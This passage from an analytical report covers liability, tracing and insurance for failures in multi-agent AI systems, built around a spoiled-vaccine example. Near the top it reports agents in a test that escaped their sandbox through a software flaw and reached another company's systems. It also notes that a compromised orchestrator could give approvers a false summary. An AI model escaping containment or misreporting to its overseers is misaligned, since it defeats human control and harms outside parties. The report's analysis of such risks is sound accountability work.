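The example works less well if the attacker fools the planning agent, because that agent can give the coding agent permission to make changes. The same is true of the clinic's purchasing agent, which is at the top of the chain. Permission for the most serious steps should therefore come from outside the orchestrator, for example from the clinic's manager or, under a group approval rule, two of the three companies. The approvers should see the original request, because a compromised orchestrator could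 give them a false summary.

Limits on time and money help too. If the purchasing agent has standing permission to place 40 orders a month worth $200,000 each, an attacker could misuse up to $8 million a month. If the manager signs a separate permission for each order, the attacker could misuse only the permission for the order in progress, provided that the manager's key is stored somewhere else.

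AGNTCY makes a similar case for tying permissions to tasks, citing a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. The agents' goal of solving a benchmark was legitimate, but they exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Narrower permissions would limit what such agents could do with their credentials but would not repair the flaw. Ibrahim and Li's guarantee holds only if every action passes through their checkpoints. Their central service would also be an attractive target for attackers, because whoever controlled it could rewrite everyone's permissions.

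The other companies therefore need to keep some power of their own. The freight agent should still reject a temperature without a unit, even when the controller's signature is valid. The stop command should also have a route that bypasses the orchestrator, such as a direct connection from the clinic's manager to the warehouse and the payment company. The warehouse could then hold the goods, and the payment company could hold the money, while somebody finds out what went wrong.

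## Tracing harm and making the controller pay

It could take months to find out exactly what went wrong with the vaccines. With a controller, the clinic can get its $200,000 back before that investigation ends. Suppose a logistics firm accepted the role for this order and agreed to cover losses of up to $200,000, whoever caused them. The clinic can claim from the firm, which can then try to recover the money from the companies that caused the loss.

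### The clinic's claim and the controller's claim

The clinic must show only that the firm accepted the order, that the vaccines spoiled before the firm's responsibility ended, and what they were worth. A signed acceptance, a temperature log and an invoice might be enough. The firm could still argue that the vaccines arrived cold and spoiled in the clinic's own refrigerator, so some tracing is still needed. But the clinic doesn't have to work out which agent left out the unit or which one misread the number.

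To recover from the wholesaler, the firm must show that the wholesaler's agent wrote 46 without a unit, that the number reached the freight agent unchanged, and that a clearer record would have saved the vaccines. It will usually also have to show that the wholesaler broke a duty. Most of this evidence is in other companies' systems, and those companies have a reason to withhold it. The wholesaler can also argue that a competent controller would have caught the error, which might reduce what the firm recovers.

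Naming a controller therefore gives the job of tracing harm to a company better equipped to do it. If that company fails to trace the harm, the clinic keeps its money, but the wholesaler pays nothing and has no financial reason to fix its shipment form.

The firm also needs a legal right to recover what it pays the clinic. It may have no contract with the wholesaler, and a court might not let it sue over money it paid under its agreement with the clinic. A membership agreement could give every controller a right to recover from members at fault. Without such an agreement, the firm could take over the clinic's claims when it pays, as insurers routinely do.

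### Joining the companies' records

Each of the four companies' logs, read alone, would show an agent following its instructions. Someone would have to read the wholesaler's and the freight company's logs together, and know which unit each company uses, to see where the meaning changed.

An investigator needs the same task number in all the logs to join them, and each entry has to identify the agent and the company behind it. Each message should also refer to the message it responds to, because the companies' clocks may not match. If the sender and receiver both sign for a message, neither can easily deny it later.

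Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry at every handoff between agents. Each entry would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has already published a common format for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decision points. Srinivasan argues that the missing parts are a standard identity linking each agent to a developer and a law requiring companies to keep the records.

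The EU AI Act mandates some of the records needed to trace harm. It requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months, but these duties do not start until December 2027 and apply to each system separately. Six months may also be too short when a patient catches a disease long after receiving a spoiled vaccine.

Logs are much more useful if they include what each agent received as well as what it produced. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with complete records and tested whether an AI investigator could find the cause. The investigator identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the investigator use the complete records and rerun the agents from a suspicious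 step raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%.

### How often software finds the right agent

Most research on attribution uses Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 groups of agents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the cases. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled some disagreements by discussion. The best AI methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

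Methods for tracing failures had improved a lot by autumn 2026. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, work backwards from the final result through the handoffs that led to it, leaving out most of the rest. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how a mistake spread and then ask a model whether fixing each suspected step would have prevented the failure. *BLADE* (2026) examines how each agent used the information it received and labels problems such as misinterpreting a source or adopting a claim without checking it. That approach seems well suited to a misread 46.

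The table pools each method's results over all 184 failures. Luo and colleagues gave their model the failed task's correct answer, which an investigator may not have.

| Method | Correct answer supplied | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of 2025 | In half of the tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | No | 69.0% | 44.6% |
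| *BLADE* | No | 64.1% | 46.7% |

A controller that relied only on such software would blame the wrong agent in about three cases out of ten. Accuracy at identifying the agent is similar on newer collections of failures. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that named the right agent in 70.8% of cases from Chen and colleagues' collection, but the right step in only 28.9%.

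Some much higher published scores come from easier tests. The method in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 91.4% of cases where researchers had planted the error, after training on other cases from the same collection. On the two parts of Who&When, where the errors arose naturally, it found the right step in 45.4% and 33.3% of cases. Long records are harder still. Across 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, Luo and colleagues' method found the exact step only 22% to 24% of the time, depending on the model.

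Finding every cause is also harder than finding one. In tests of the system in *AgentSoV* (2026) with several interacting faults, its first suspect was correct 89.7% of the time, but it identified the complete set of faults only 46.8% of the time. The logistics firm would want the complete set, since each company at fault is another source of repayment.

The low scores may partly reflect how researchers define a right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several reasonable explanations and that tests that accept only one culprit make models look worse than they are. In the vaccine order, Zhang and colleagues' definition points to the wholesaler's agent, because adding the unit was the earliest correction that would have saved the vaccines. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it had the job of catching the mistake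 and failed. If the freight agent had been responsible for confirming units, they would blame the freight company. The same facts could therefore support a claim against either company.

These tools can still save investigators a lot of time by suggesting where to look. But a company facing a $200,000 claim has a reason to hide or edit the records, and nobody had one in the Who&When tasks, which were mostly research questions that agents tackled within a single system.

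### Signed evidence and degrees of blame

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses both problems with a system that protects the records and can blame several parties or none. Every agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. At regular intervals, the system computes a short code from all the messages in that period and the previous code. Changing a single message would change the code. The companies, their insurers and a regulator all keep copies, so none of them can rewrite the record unnoticed. If the freight company deleted the message containing 46, the receipts and later citations would reveal the gap.

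After an accident, somebody defines the harm, for example "the vaccines rose above 8°C". Audita follows the citations back from that event and discards any message that never had its intended effect, such as a request for an uncooled truck that the warehouse rejected. It then reruns the task with different messages changed, to find out which changes would have prevented the harm. Each cause gets a grade,

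ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| is the number of messages that must change together to prevent the harm, and |W| is the number of other facts the system must hold fixed to show this. No smaller set of changes may work. If adding the unit would have saved the vaccines by itself, the wholesaler's grade is 1. If booking a refrigerated truck would also have saved them, the freight company's grade is 1 too. But if two agents had each sent an instruction that was enough to spoil the vaccines, both instructions would have to change, and each agent's grade would be ½.

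The grades measure each company's involvement, not its share of the loss. Two companies with a grade of 1 can't both repay the whole loss, so a contract or a court must still divide it.

Audita also separates causing harm from being at fault. It finds a party culpable only if that party's own signed conduct broke a duty registered beforehand. When Du and Chen changed the registered duties but kept the causes the same, findings of culpability changed in about 70% of cases. In the vaccine order, if no rule required a unit, Audita could find that the wholesaler's record contributed to the loss but that the wholesaler was not at fault. The logistics firm might then pay the clinic $200,000 and recover nothing, even with perfect records.

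In one set of tests, Du and Chen planted faults in groups of agents solving school mathematics problems and examined 145 resulting failures. In 138 of them, both an agent that solved the problem badly and an agent that failed to combine the answers correctly caused the failure, so a method that names one culprit would have missed the other. They measured error as the distance between a method's grades and the true ones. An ordinary AI judge had an average error of 0.589, and Audita, which did not see the correct answers, had an average error of 0.159. However, the true grades used the same theory of responsibility as Audita, which gives Audita an advantage over a judge that names a single culprit.

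Du and Chen also simulated more than 1,000 robot accidents, using patterns from 42 real accident reports. Audita exactly recovered the responsibility built into the simulations. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, it assigned no blame, while AI judges always named somebody, even when the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer.

The security tests are the most relevant to the risk that companies cheat. Forged messages framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts when the records were unsigned, but did not change Audita's verdict when the records were signed. Deleting messages made Audita's grades less certain, and it reported who had written the missing messages. Agents with valid keys could still manipulate events so that an innocent agent helped cause the harm. In 600 such attacks, Audita never found the innocent agent culpable and always identified the attacker.

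Nobody has yet tested Audita on real robots or commercial systems. Its exact results require rerunning the agents under identical conditions, but hosted commercial models may respond differently each time. In the vaccine order, the freight company would also have to let an outsider rerun its agent. On the original Who&When records, which nobody can rerun, a simplified version identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 51.1% for the best AI judge using the same model. Audita can trace only what the agents record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but still assigned none to an innocent party.

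### Recovering $50,000 of a $200,000 loss

Suppose the four companies had agreed to label every temperature, and the joined records prove that the wholesaler broke that agreement. The firm has paid the clinic $200,000, but the wholesaler's contract limits its liability to $50,000. The firm recovers that amount and bears the other $150,000. Such limits are common in freight. American law, for example, lets road carriers limit their liability for cargo by written agreement with the customer.

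A limit of $50,000 can still give the wholesaler enough reason to be careful. Suppose the $200 label would have cut the risk of spoilage from 6% to 1%, as the $3,000 check would. If the firm can always prove its case, adding the label saves the wholesaler an average of $2,500 per order. But if poor records mean the firm can prove its case in only one of every fifteen failures, the average saving falls to about $167. That is less than the label costs, so a limit that looks adequate in the contract no longer gives the wholesaler a financial reason to add it.

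If the firm buys the $3,000 check, 1% of shipments still spoil, so a right to recover $50,000 is worth at most $500 per order. The firm would need to charge at least $4,500 to cover the check and the remaining risk. It shouldn't spend more than $500 an order on joined records for recovery alone, though the same records could help it prevent the next failure.

The companies could settle these disputes without waiting for a full trial. In British construction, either party to a contract can refer a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. The losing party must pay but can reopen the dispute later in court or arbitration. A membership agreement for agents could copy this. It could also require a company that cannot produce its record of a handoff to pay its share unless it proves it was not at fault.

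### A controller with $40,000

The clinic can recover only what the controller is able to pay. A logistics firm with $40,000 has the same weak incentive as the poorly funded carrier described earlier. The $3,000 check saves it only $2,000 on average, so it will skip the check. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

The clinic might not even get the $40,000. In a bankruptcy, lenders with security over the firm's property are normally paid first, and ordinary creditors share what is left in proportion to what the firm owes them. If the firm owes other ordinary creditors another $200,000, the clinic would receive half of the $40,000. The $50,000 that the firm has a right to recover from the wholesaler could be divided the same way. The agreement should let the clinic claim that money directly from the wholesaler if the controller fails.

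A minimum-assets rule would help. As calculated earlier, a controller will buy the check only if it has at least $60,000 at stake, and it needs $200,000 to pay the clinic in full. But a firm with $200,000 might accept 40 similar orders in a month, so the minimum should rise with the total value of the tasks a controller has accepted. Regulators or members would also have to review each controller's accounts regularly, because a firm could meet the requirement on the day of its appointment and spend the money the next week.

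A bond is harder for the firm to spend. If the firm deposits $200,000 with an independent party for the clinic's benefit, the money remains available if the firm goes bankrupt, and the firm stands to lose all of it. A small firm would more likely pay a bonding company to guarantee the sum. The bonding company would pay the clinic and then seek repayment from the firm. It could collect only what the firm has, so the firm would still have too little reason to buy the check unless the bonding company required it.

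The United States already has a similar requirement for freight brokers, which arrange for other companies to transport goods. A broker must maintain a $75,000 bond or trust fund. A cash deposit of that size would make the $3,000 check worthwhile, but it would cover less than half of the clinic's loss, and several claimants may have to share a broker's bond.

Insurance can protect the clinic at a lower initial cost. If the insurer charges only for expected claims, covering the order costs $12,000 without the check and $2,000 with it. An insured firm will therefore spend $3,000 on the check to save $10,000 on its premium, provided the insurer can confirm that the check took place. Joined records would also help the insurer confirm this.

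The firm with $40,000 would not buy this insurance voluntarily. The check and the premium would cost it $5,000 per order, while going uninsured and skipping the check would cost it an average of $2,400. The firm could therefore undercut responsible firms, as in the auction described earlier. That is the main argument for making insurance compulsory, as most countries do for drivers. In Britain, a fund that motor insurers pay for compensates people injured by uninsured drivers. A similar fund could protect the clinic if a controller went uninsured, though the insured controllers would pay for the uninsured ones.

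### What insurers offer

Several companies sold specialist AI insurance by 2026. The German insurer Munich Re has covered poor performance by AI models since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for businesses facing claims over AI tools that performed worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched publicly the same year, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and independent audits. This resembles the discounted premium in the vaccine example, because an insurer that audits an agent can refuse to cover careless companies or charge them more.

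Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, offers optional wording that lets them exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The wording took effect in January 2026, so a logistics firm's existing policy may not cover its work as a controller.

The controller would also need insurance for agents that other companies built and run. This is harder to price than insurance for its own agent, because the insurer may not know which agents will join the task. Insurers also depend on claims not all arriving at once, and an update to one widely used model could cause similar errors for many controllers on the same day. Insurers might limit total payments for a single cause, which would leave some victims of such an update unpaid.

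### Comparing the sanctions

A controller might face sanctions besides paying damages. Most of these already exist in some form, but they were not designed for a company in charge of several developers' agents.

| Who acts | What they can do now | What would need a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Award damages, order a company to stop, and make it produce records | Hold the controller liable for the whole group's work because of its role |
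| Regulator | Fine companies or stop unsafe work under existing laws | Penalise a controller for failing to supervise the group |
| Contract partner | Withhold payment, end the contract or claim on an agreed bond | Recover from every company in the chain, including those with no direct contract |
| Platform | Suspend an agent or expel its owner under the platform's terms | Share exclusions with other platforms |

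Courts are slow, but they can order compensation for the clinic and force companies to hand over evidence. In American federal courts, if a company destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge may tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable to the company. This gives the freight company a reason to preserve its log even without a special law for agents.

A regulator can act before anyone has suffered a loss. European data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and order it to stop processing data. Britain's workplace safety inspectors can stop dangerous work immediately. These powers apply only to breaches of the laws that regulators enforce, and a missing temperature unit might not breach any. A fine normally goes to the government, so if the controller is short of money, a large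 fine could leave less to compensate the clinic.

Contract partners can act faster because they agreed on the consequences beforehand. The clinic, for example, can hold back the firm's fee until it has inspected the vaccines. But English and American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed penalty far out of proportion to the interest it protects. The scheme described earlier, in which all four companies would lose $200,000 each over one $200,000 shipment, could fail for that reason.

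The threat of exclusion from a platform may persuade even a controller with little money to take precautions. Suppose the firm with $40,000 expects to earn another $100,000 from future work on the platform. If a spoiled shipment would cost it both sums, the $3,000 check saves it an average of $7,000, so it will buy the check. Exclusion doesn't compensate the clinic, however, so the platform should still require a bond or insurance.

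A platform should expel a controller for skipping a required check or hiding records, rather than after every spoiled shipment, and the controller should be able to appeal. Even with the check, 1% of shipments spoil, so a careful firm handling 40 orders a month would have about a 33% chance of at least one failure each month.

Payment networks have a partial solution for expelled companies that return under new names. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants whose banks have cut them off for reasons such as fraud, including the names of the merchants' owners. Banks consult it before accepting a new merchant, and an entry normally stays for five years. Platforms for AI agents could share a similar list of controllers, but they would first need to verify who owns each one.
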